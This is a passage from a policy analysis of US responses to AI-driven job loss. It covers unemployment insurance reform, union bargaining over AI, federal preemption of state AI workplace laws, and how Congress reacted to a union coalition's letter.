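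The bill would work better if it had employers report facts they have on file, such as which AI tools they use and how many people they employ in each occupation. Economists could then estimate AI's effect on jobs by comparing companies. The reports the bill does require would still be somewhat useful for tracking trends, if employers' bias stayed about the same from quarter to quarter.

Other members want a commission to study the problem first. The Economy of the Future Commission Act, from Senators Warner and Mike Rounds (R) and Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Sara Jacobs (D), would bring together lawmakers and experts. According to MeriTalk (2026), the commission would report within seven months on how AI is likely to affect jobs and the economy, and within 13 months on what laws to pass. MeriTalk's article cites a projection of about 100 million lost jobs, at least six times McKinsey's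 highest figure for workers who may need to move, so Congress could use help judging forecasts. But a 13-month study is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that workers "cannot afford to wait", and Congress could improve unemployment benefits without knowing which forecast is right.

### From the 2024 recommendations to the playbook

After the letter, the lead organizations began publishing what they call a pro-worker AI policy playbook. It builds on recommendations that the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) issued in 2024 with the Center for American Progress, the National Employment Law Project and the group now called We Build Progress. EPI's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* has three parts. One would make collective bargaining easier. Another would strengthen unemployment insurance and aim for very low unemployment, so that people could leave bad jobs. The third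 covers employment protections, including limits on workplace monitoring and a ban on firing people without human involvement.

The playbook's brief on unemployment insurance came out on 21 October 2026, nearly six weeks before its brief on collective bargaining. They cover the two parts of the 2024 plan least related to AI itself, as one would expect from organizations that see employer power as the underlying problem.

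### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Employers fund it through payroll taxes, and each state sets its own benefits under loose federal rules. The average benefit replaces less than 40 percent of wages, according to the Economic Policy Institute, and many states have cut the maximum duration below the traditional 26 weeks.

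The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, by Mary Beech, recommends five changes:

- raise benefits and pay them for longer
- widen eligibility and make it more uniform across states
- align employers' incentives with workers' access to benefits
- design the delivery of benefits around workers' needs and power
- build better data systems to support people looking for work

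In most states, an employer's tax rate goes up when its former workers collect unemployment benefits. This discourages layoffs, but it also gives the employer a reason to contest claims.

#### A worked example

Suppose a Florida office worker earning $1,000 a week loses her job and needs 20 weeks to find another. Florida's formula would give her half her pay, or $500 a week, but the state caps benefits at $275. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the state also stops paying after 12 weeks. She would collect $3,300 in benefits against $20,000 in lost pay, with none for the last eight weeks.

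The table compares this with three versions of a reformed system. The 26-week minimum comes from a bill by the Democrats Ron Wyden, Michael Bennet and Don Beyer, which the National Employment Law Project supports in *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. The higher benefit rates are assumptions to show how much the choice of rate matters. The figures exclude taxes and any unpaid waiting week.

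| Rules | Weekly benefit | Maximum weeks | Total over 20 weeks | Share of lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida today | $275 | 12 | $3,300 | 16.5% |
| Longer duration, same cap | $275 | 26 | $5,500 | 27.5% |
| Longer duration, half of pay | $500 | 26 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Longer duration, three-quarters of pay | $750 | 26 | $15,000 | 75% |

Extending the duration alone would give her another $2,200. Raising the cap matters more, because even with 26 weeks of benefits she would have to live on little more than a quarter of her old pay. Florida allows more than 12 weeks when its unemployment rate goes above 5 percent, but AI could eliminate jobs in a few occupations without pushing the state's overall rate that high.

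#### Why not a separate program for AI

Congress could instead create special benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI, and AI companies have proposed their own ways to help displaced workers. Beech's brief raises doubts about a stand-alone program, partly because it would be difficult to decide who is eligible and Congress would have to keep renewing it.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, had both problems. Workers had to show that trade was the cause, and the program stopped taking new applicants in 2022 after Congress failed to renew it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes a similar program for coders because nobody yet knows which workers will need help. The office worker in Florida would face the same problem as the bank manager filling in the Labor Department's form. She would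 have to prove that AI caused her job loss, with far less information than her employer has.

The case for acting early comes from the pandemic. Weekly unemployment claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million, according to the National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), and Congress hurriedly added three temporary programs to cover more people, pay them for longer and raise their benefits. Equitable Growth notes that expanded eligibility raised the share of unemployed people receiving benefits to as much as 88 percent, though the share varied widely between states. Congress was able to widen the system in an emergency, but it let the changes expire.

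#### Cost and work incentives

Paying the Florida worker half her wages for 20 weeks would cost $6,700 more than paying her under the current rules, and paying three-quarters would cost $11,700 more. For a million workers in her position, the added cost would be $6.7 billion to $11.7 billion. Most states' unemployment funds already fall short of federal solvency standards.

The National Employment Law Project replies in *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. That may be true in a deep recession, when shops and workers are idle, but the effect should be smaller if AI displaces people while the rest of the economy is strong. Even at that rate, the benefits would not pay for themselves, because only part of the activity would return to the government as taxes.

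Florida's unemployment tax base is very low. Employers pay the tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, so about 87 percent of a $52,000 salary is exempt. Raising the base would bring in money without raising rates, but it would also make hiring slightly more expensive when weak hiring seems to be the main problem. That is an argument for covering some of the cost of benefits from general taxes.

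Another objection is that generous benefits discourage people from taking jobs, and they do have some effect. Kyle Coombs and colleagues (2022) studied states that ended pandemic benefits early, in the summer of 2021. Among workers who had been unemployed, the share receiving benefits fell by 35 percentage points compared with other states, but the share with a job rose by only 4.4 points, so most people who lost benefits did not quickly find work. EPI similarly says that states' cuts to how long benefits last have not raised employment rates. Replacing three-quarters of wages could still discourage more people, because the incentive to wait grows with the benefit. If benefits replaced half her wages, the office worker would still lose $500 for each week she stayed out of work.

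#### The people it would miss

The more serious limitation is that unemployment insurance covers only temporary gaps between jobs. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Congress did not design it for large, lasting disruptions or for retraining. Twenty-six weeks of benefits would do little for a call center worker if the whole occupation were shrinking. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

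The system also excludes most new graduates, because eligibility depends on past earnings. A reform that only raised benefits for laid-off workers would therefore miss them, even though the evidence of harm from AI is best for this group. The wider eligibility Beech calls for could fix this if it included people looking for a first job. *Solidarity Insurance*, a proposal from PERI, an economic research institute at the University of Massachusetts, does include them, along with people who quit because AI has made their working conditions much worse.

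### Collective bargaining over AI

In its brief on bargaining, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them respond. Under current law, a private employer must negotiate with its workers' union over pay, hours and working conditions. The employer usually has to discuss the effects of new technology, such as layoffs, but it can often decide on its own whether to buy the technology. EPI's 2024 recommendations therefore asked Congress to clarify the right to bargain about AI.

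Some unions have already won contract terms on it:

- The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios says that AI cannot be credited as a writer and that its output is not source material. A studio therefore can't reduce a writer's credit or pay by providing a chatbot's draft to rewrite. It must disclose AI-generated material it gives to writers, and it can't require them to use AI.
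- The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with large Las Vegas casino companies provide advance notice of new technology, training, and severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates a job.
- In 2023, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and Microsoft's game company ZeniMax agreed that the company would notify the union when AI might affect its members' work and bargain over the effects if asked.

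The casino clause is the easiest to value, since a worker with ten years of service would get $20,000, about six times what Florida would pay the laid-off office worker. The writers got control over how the studios use AI in their work, which money can't easily replace. The ZeniMax agreement is weaker because the company can give notice, negotiate and still go ahead. *Negotiating Tech*, a larger inventory kept by the University of California, Berkeley's Labor Center, contains clauses like these that other unions can copy.

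#### The PRO Act and first contracts

The playbook's best-known proposal is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, the act would strengthen protection against retaliation and ban mandatory meetings at which employers argue against unions. It would also change how the law classifies independent contractors and franchise workers so that more of them could organize. Employers could face civil penalties of up to $50,000 for many labor law violations. The National Labor Relations Board currently cannot impose fines.

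The PRO Act would also provide for mediation and then binding arbitration if a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract. This matters for AI because first contracts often take more than a year to negotiate, and an employer could replace much of its software or staff in that time. The Economic Policy Institute reported that the House passed a narrower bill on first contracts, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, in June 2026. Based on evidence from Canada, the Center for American Progress expects that bill to raise private-sector union membership only slightly.

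#### Low union membership

Only about 6 percent of private sector workers belong to a union. Even if Congress passed the PRO Act now, organizing most workplaces would take many years. Unions also bargain for people who already have jobs, and contract terms that protect those workers from layoffs could make employers more reluctant to hire beginners. That would make things worse for the graduates in the Census Bureau's study.

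Supporters of sectoral bargaining see it as an answer to low union membership, because a union negotiates one agreement for a whole industry or occupation, including companies whose workers never voted for a union. If every call center had to give six months' notice and severance pay before automating jobs, no company could undercut the others by skipping them. Call centers could still move the work abroad, so the approach suits hospitals and hotels better. The PRO Act does not include sectoral bargaining, but EPI recommended in 2024 that Congress consider it. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* came out the same day as the playbook's brief on unemployment insurance.

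A related idea is an industry standards board, on which representatives of workers, employers and usually the government set minimum terms for an industry. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommended both approaches in November as ways to give workers more say over AI. A board can set standards where there is no union, but they may be weak if workers have no organization to push for better ones.

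States have started to experiment with collective bargaining for rideshare drivers. Massachusetts now has the largest new private sector bargaining unit in 85 years, according to the Center for American Progress, and in 2026 Illinois became the third state in two years to pass a law letting drivers bargain. States can do this because rideshare companies treat drivers as contractors, who fall outside federal labor law. Federal law largely prevents states from setting up their own bargaining systems for private sector employees, so office workers would need an act of Congress to get a similar system.

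*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment insurance and retraining, to address both low union membership and weak benefits. Laid-off workers would then meet a union when they applied for benefits, even if their workplace never had one. In Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Belgium, where unions have long helped to administer unemployment benefits, roughly half of workers or more are union members. The idea is appealing for unions, but Congress would have to give them a public function that many Republicans would regard as a recruiting subsidy. Unions would also have to serve people who do not want to join, and serve them better than the understaffed state agencies they replaced.

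## Federal minimum standards and state AI laws

The worker bills that the signatories seem to have praised would all leave stronger state laws in force, unlike the national AI law that President Trump wants. The difference usually depends on a sentence or two near the end of a bill, and the demand for "a floor, not a ceiling" is about how Congress words those sentences.

### How federal law overrides state law

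Congress often states in a law which state laws it overrides. Lawyers call this express preemption. ERISA, the 1974 law on workplace pension and health plans, overrides state laws that "relate to" those plans. The phrase is so broad that courts have spent 50 years deciding what it covers, and states have had trouble regulating many employers' health plans.

Under conflict preemption, a federal law can override a state rule even if Congress never mentioned state law. A court sets aside the state rule if nobody could obey both it and the federal rule, or if it would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court decided that an injured driver could not sue Honda under local law for leaving out the airbag, because such lawsuits would have taken away that choice.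 The Court ruled this way even though the federal statute had a clause preserving people's right to sue. A federal AI law that deliberately let employers choose how to test their software could therefore override a stricter state test.

Courts can also find that federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for the states (field preemption). They then strike down even state rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is the usual example. Federal labor law has a similar effect on private sector collective bargaining. Congress has regulated far too little of AI for field preemption to apply.

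The wording of the federal minimum wage law lets states set higher minimums. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, paying the federal wage does not "excuse noncompliance" with a higher state or local one. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Employers in Washington State must pay at least the state's 2026 minimum of $17.13. Georgia's law sets only $5.15, so most employers there must pay at least the federal minimum. If Congress had instead barred states from requiring more than the federal wage, a full-time worker on Washington's minimum could lose $9.88 an hour, or about $395 a week.

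The signatories could have cited a closer precedent for the workplace, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. It bars most private employers from giving workers lie detector tests, and it leaves in force any state law or union contract that is "more restrictive". With it, Congress set a minimum standard for employers' use of a machine to judge people.

### A monitoring law under different federal rules

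New York requires employers to notify workers in writing before monitoring their email, phones or internet use. Suppose another state has a more detailed law, which requires employers to tell workers in writing, before monitoring them with software, what data will be collected and who will see it. It fines employers $500 for each worker they don't tell. A company employs 200 people in that state and 200 in a neighboring state with no such law. Congress then requires every employer to put one sentence in the staff handbook saying that it may monitor workers.

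| Federal law | Workers in the state with the notice law | Workers across the border |
|---|---|---|
| None | Detailed written notice | Nothing |
| Handbook rule as a minimum | Detailed written notice | One sentence in the handbook |
| Handbook rule as a maximum | One sentence in the handbook | One sentence in the handbook |
| Moratorium with no federal standard | Nothing, until it ends | Nothing |
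| Moratorium plus the handbook rule | One sentence, until the moratorium ends | One sentence in the handbook |

Under the maximum, the company no longer risks a state fine of up to $100,000. The state keeps its law under the moratorium but can't enforce it, so the company can ignore it for ten years, or however long Congress chooses.

A state law that covers all electronic monitoring, including ordinary cameras, might survive a federal ban on state "AI laws", but one that applies only to AI tools probably would not. States that expect preemption therefore have a reason to regulate what employers do to workers and leave out the word "AI".

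A federal maximum can be better for workers than a minimum. If Congress required detailed notice and human review everywhere and barred states from going further, workers in most states would be better off than they are now, and better off than under a minimum that required only the handbook sentence. The signatories' objection makes most sense as a prediction that Congress would set a weak standard and then fail to update it.

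### Two failed attempts in 2025

In May 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems, with no federal standard in their place. The Senate was using a special procedure that needs only a simple majority but limits a bill to budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Unions opposed it in their June letter, calling the states "our last line of defense", according to TTD.

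Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The near-unanimous vote to remove the provision is good evidence that this moratorium was unpopular, but much weaker evidence of how senators would vote on preemption that came with a federal standard. Cruz also voted for removal, and once the compromise had collapsed, senators who liked the idea of preemption had little reason to go on record defending a provision that was going to fail.

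House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the plan, according to Weaver and Cease in *2025’s Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. The attorneys general singled out risks to children, not workers. The House leaders dropped the plan in early December, and neither chamber voted on it.

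### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December. In it, he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and of state laws that regulate beyond state borders. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results.

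A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump directed federal agencies to use powers they already had, or might have.

| Tool | What Trump ordered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | A judge has to find the state law unlawful |
| A list | The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws within 90 days | The list does not change any state law |
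| Broadband money | States with listed laws lose funds not used for building networks | Applies only as far as federal law allows |
| Other grants | Agencies consider requiring states not to pass or enforce such laws | Agencies need authority from Congress to add conditions |
| Communications regulator (FCC) | It considers a disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state laws | Congress gave it power over communications, not AI in general |
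| Consumer regulator (FTC) | It explains when state laws that alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception | Courts do not have to follow a policy statement |

One of the task force's theories for the lawsuits, that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, faces a difficult precedent. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A rule about how a California employer treats a California worker is much easier to defend than the pork ban.

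The funding conditions are also open to challenge. The Supreme Court requires such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the funding. Trump told the Commerce Department to describe how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects, presumably to establish that connection. A warehouse's duty to explain a dismissal has no obvious effect on those projects.

#### Did the order "purport to block" the states?

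The signatories wrote that the order "purports to block states from protecting their own residents". This is inaccurate, because no section of it forbids states from passing or enforcing laws. The closest it comes is a statement that a future national framework "must forbid" conflicting state laws, and Trump acknowledged that this would require Congress.

Many journalists also wrongly reported that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized their headlines. HR Dive more carefully described the order as "aiming to block some" of them. The signatories were right that the order offered "no federal alternative", since it only told two advisers to prepare a proposal. They also called it a blatant infringement of states' rights, a legal opinion that would be strongest against a funding condition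 that Congress had not authorized.

Threats to withhold federal money can still change what states do. About $20 billion in broadband money remained on hold at the end of June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The official in charge promised new guidance "this summer", although Trump's deadline for setting the conditions had been in March. Until the guidance came out, a state legislator considering an AI bill could not know how much of that money the state might lose by passing it.

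Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, described such a condition on a $1.42 billion broadband grant, which Governor Gavin Newsom had until 1 November to accept. If California took the money, it could not enforce its own internet regulations for 14 years. That is longer than the moratorium the Senate rejected, though it would bind only one state and does not concern AI.

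### The March 2026 framework

The four-page proposal that Trump had ordered came out on 20 March. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes its recommendations as non-binding.

The workers section of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing programs, expand research on how AI changes the tasks people do, and help land-grant universities run demonstration projects and youth programs. It recommends no limits on monitoring or automated decisions. Bloomberg Law noted that a proposal elsewhere in the document, a federal protection against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, could help some workers. This protection would be useful to actors and musicians but not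 to most employees.

The administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their zoning laws, their rules on their own use of AI, and generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. An ordinary state ban on job discrimination should therefore still apply when an employer discriminates using software.

The White House says states should not unduly burden the use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI." This sentence does not mention workers, but it is the most important one for them. Dismissing someone for a low score is usually lawful if a supervisor calculated the score by hand. A state law that requires human review only when software produced the score would burden an otherwise lawful activity, and Congress could override it on that basis. Most of the protections the AFL-CIO wants would similarly restrict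 lawful activities only when they involve AI.

The signatories' claim that the framework would "severely curtail" states' power to regulate AI is therefore fair, at least for the workplace, but it depends on how Congress defines an "undue" burden, which the White House left open. The exception for public employers could also matter, because it would let states keep protecting teachers and other government workers while private sector workers lost similar protections.

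### What the courts have decided

Attorney General Pam Bondi launched the task force on 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The administration first went to court against a state AI law in April, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had sued Colorado on 9 April over the state's 2024 AI law, arguing among other things that the law violated developers' freedom of speech.

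The Justice Department's complaint accused Colorado of violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The complaint did not argue that the executive order overrode Colorado's law. The 2024 law required companies to guard against software that harmed one group more than others, but exempted efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. The AI Civil Rights Act has a similar exemption, so a ruling for the Justice Department could create legal problems for that bill too.

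In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, objected to making models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI". This objection makes less sense for hiring software, which ranks applicants by predicting who will do well, because a biased prediction is often inaccurate. It might be reasonable for a chatbot that gives false answers to factual questions.

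No judge ruled on these arguments. On 27 April, the day before the signatories sent their letter, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado. xAI would wait to request an injunction until Colorado had written its detailed rules, and the state would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Colorado had its own reason to agree, since its legislature was about to rewrite the law. The state's attorney general promised not to enforce either version of the law until the rulemaking was over, according to the joint motion quoted by StateScoop, which covers state government technology.

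Judges in two other states have refused to block AI laws that xAI challenged:

- In Minnesota, xAI sued over a ban on software that creates fake nude images of people. A federal court denied an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company appealed the same day.
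- In California, xAI challenged a law that makes AI companies disclose what data they use to train their models. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the company lost its request for an injunction and appealed.

These rulings are only mildly encouraging for states. Neither law is about work, and the Minnesota court mostly faulted xAI's timing. Neither court decided whether the administration can use federal money to make states give up their AI laws.

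### State workplace laws

States have kept passing AI laws despite the order. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI, which Trump had warned them not to do six months earlier. The table lists the main laws and rules that affect employers' use of software.

| Place | What workers or applicants get | Status in early December 2026 |
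|---|---|---|
| New York State | Written notice that an employer monitors email, phones or internet use | In force since 2022 |
| New York City | Yearly bias audits of some hiring and promotion tools, with notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois | Notice of AI in hiring, discipline and dismissal, and a ban on discriminatory uses | In force since January 2026 |
| California, civil rights rules | A ban on discrimination through automated decision systems | In force since October 2025 |
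| California, privacy rules | Notice and other rights when businesses automate important decisions | Start in January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | Human review of automated discipline and dismissal | Starts in July 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice and human review for important decisions | Starts in January 2027 |

Fewer than six states have anything this specific, which supports the signatories' statement that "not all states are taking action". The rules also vary widely in strength, and New York City's law is an example of a weak one. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so outsiders could not tell whether an employer that had posted nothing was breaking the law or exempt.

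#### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It would have required employers and other companies that use high-risk systems to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect.

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, covers software that materially influences "consequential decisions" in areas including employment. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the law now focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

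This is a serious loss for job applicants. An applicant whom software ranks low can ask for a review, but can rarely tell from one rejection that the software ranks Black men lower in general. Only a company or regulator with data on many applicants can see that, and the 2024 law would have required companies to look for it. Colorado's older ban on job discrimination still applies, but someone has to discover the discrimination before the ban can be enforced.

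The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that Colorado's new AI law will give employees and job applicants rights to notice that the state's general privacy law does not. For now, workers are covered by neither AI law, because the original act never took effect and its replacement starts on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by that date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

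Trump was probably only part of the reason for Colorado's retreat. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists federal pressure among the concerns behind it, along with the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI law. But Colorado's lawmakers had been trying to revise their law ever since Polis signed it in 2024, and the new bill had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They would probably have weakened the law even without the lawsuit, though perhaps by less.

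#### California's worker bills

California moved in the opposite direction. By 30 September 2026, the last day for acting on bills, Governor Newsom had signed seven of the nine bills that unions had demanded, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

SB 947 is the most important of the bills for this dispute. In 2025, the governor vetoed an earlier version that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive quoted his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The new version covers only discipline and dismissal, and it bars employers from relying solely on automated systems for those decisions. Employers that rely primarily on such a system must have a person review the output, notify the worker and provide access to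 the data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

From July 2027, the warehouse packer whose scanner counted a broken conveyor against her would therefore have a good chance of keeping her job in California.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed the other new laws it had sponsored or supported. The ones most relevant to the letter:

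- SB 951 makes employers give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, and has the state study AI's effects on hiring.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. It would not obviously stop a scanner from counting the minutes a worker spends there.
- AB 1883 bans using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data on their brain activity.
- SB 928 and AB 2148 prevent public universities and schools from replacing faculty and other staff with AI.

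The law on emotions addresses an existing practice. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that software meant to score her empathy had caused her trouble because her voice is hoarse.

AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the laws "some of the strongest state legislation in the country". Unions had unusual leverage because they had told Newsom, who is expected to run for president, that the bills would affect their support for him. Governors without such ambitions may be harder to persuade. The vote was less bipartisan than the polls in the letter suggest. The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 to 14 along party lines, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills*.

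SB 947 also illustrates what a federal maximum could override. Its limits on dismissals depend on whether software was involved, so it would be an obvious candidate for preemption under the White House's framework. The laws for public universities and schools would be safer, since the framework lets states regulate their own use of AI.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that 50 sets of rules would cost too much. Companies would certainly have some costs, since they have to find out what each state requires. A large employer can spread the legal fees over thousands of workers, but a software company with 15 employees in ten states can't, so Trump's point about start-ups has some merit. The Farm Bureau, which opposed SB 947, also complained of "compliance burdens and legal risk" from regulating low-risk tools.

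But neither the executive order nor the March framework contains an estimate of what a patchwork of state laws would cost. The best-known estimate is for privacy laws. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated that different privacy laws in all 50 states could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure assumed every state would pass a privacy law, and the laws covered nearly all handling of personal data. It is a poor guide to the cost of notifying workers or reviewing dismissals in a handful of states.

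State rules can also differ without conflicting. If five states require different notices about monitoring, an employer can usually write one notice that satisfies all five. Real conflicts are harder to find. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, while Illinois requires them to delete some video interviews within 30 days if the applicant asks. These rules generally apply to applicants for jobs in different states, so an employer can comply with both, though keeping two procedures is inconvenient.

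The argument from interstate markets is better, though it mostly applies to companies that build AI models. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so California's rules on training could become rules for the whole country, including for people who never voted for California's legislators. A warehouse or office is in one state. States have long set their own workplace rules on wages, breaks and injuries, and national employers have complied with them. Hiring software is in between, because a vendor sells the same product to employers in many states and may have to redesign it for the strictest one.

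Congress could therefore set a single standard for developing models and leave workplace rules to the states. A House draft released in June moved partly in this direction, since its three-year ban applied to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This division would be hard to draft because a state law that requires a vendor to test hiring software for bias regulates both the employer's conduct and the product's design.

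### The signatories' reply

The signatories wrote that states need "room to innovate" and that a static federal framework "would guarantee that protections will swiftly become obsolete". They did not answer the argument about cost.

"Guarantee" is too strong, but there is good evidence for the worry. Congress has not raised the federal minimum wage for 17 years, and about 30 states have set higher ones. Because the federal wage is only a minimum, its age does little harm to workers in those states. AI changes much faster than the cost of living, so a federal maximum on AI protections could go out of date sooner, and no state could give its workers anything better.

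The evidence that states innovate well is mixed, and an employer could cite it as proof that states are bad at regulating AI. California legislators responded to the 2025 veto with a narrower law. Colorado passed an ambitious law, delayed it and then repealed it before it protected anyone. New York City wrote a law that most employers appear to have ignored. These mistakes stayed within one state or city. Legislators there could fix them, and other states could avoid copying them. A mistake in a federal maximum would apply to the whole country, and correcting it would take another act of Congress.

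Some signatories might accept preemption in exchange for strong enough federal protections. AFSCME, the public employees' union, also signed the June letter against the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published by the advocacy group Check My Ads. That coalition wrote that Congress had "no business taking those laws away" until it was ready to offer far stronger protections in each area. In the April letter, however, the groups ask that even a strong federal standard be only a minimum. This position is safer for workers but gives companies less reason to support a federal law.

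Congress could lower the cost of a federal minimum by creating a standard notice and a standard bias audit that every state had to accept as evidence of compliance, while still allowing states to ask for more information. A small employer in ten states would then start from one form instead of ten. The signatories could have offered something like this to members of Congress who worry about start-ups, with little loss to workers.

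## How Congress and the White House responded

No member of Congress is known to have replied publicly to the letter. On the day it was sent, HR Dive tried to reach the leaders of the Senate and House AI groups but got no answer before its deadline. The White House is not known to have replied either, and no known bill cites the letter. Someone may have mentioned it in a hearing or answered it privately. Any influence it had can only be inferred from what lawmakers did about AI afterwards, and most of that has other explanations.

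### The Labor Caucus and the House Democratic Commission

The signatories already had allies in the House. On 5 March, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Debbie Dingell, Steven Horsford, Donald Norcross and Mark Pocan, the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus, sent the House Democratic Commission their own list of requests. They were probably among the labor experts the signatories wanted the commission to rely on.

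Both letters ask for worker-centered policy, use the same Gallup survey, and object to a federal override of state AI laws. But the caucus was much more specific, and it wanted the party to make labor rights and collective bargaining central to its AI policy, a subject the April letter leaves out. Its requests touch on all eight priorities in the AFL-CIO's 2025 principles, including less obvious ones such as copyright, government purchasing and a role for workers in research, so the co-chairs probably worked from that document.

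The caucus wanted the commission to oppose federal preemption of state law outright. The April signatories asked instead for a federal minimum, which is harder to draft. The caucus also chose more relevant polls than the signatories did. In one, by Quinnipiac University, 64 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI tools that screen job applications.

The clearest action since then by the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy came on 4 June, when its three co-chairs rejected a bipartisan draft of a national AI law within hours of its release. They wrote in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They said they had spent months working with civil society, industry, labor and academia, and that many of those organizations shared their view. According to Legis1, a site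 that follows Congress, co-chair Ted Lieu later told a press conference that there were "a lot of issues it does not cover" and faulted the sponsors for not building consensus first.

Most of the April signatories were presumably pleased, since the draft would have overridden some state laws. But the co-chairs mentioned neither state law nor protections for workers in their statement, and they listed labor as one of several groups they consulted. The statement is weak evidence that the commission was relying on its labor experts, and there is no evidence that the April letter influenced it.

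Six weeks later, in July, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had signed the April letter, urged the commission to support mandatory bias testing, put disparate impact liability into law and exclude "any preemption language" from a comprehensive bill. The commission does not appear to have published recommendations on workers by early December.

### The Great American AI Act

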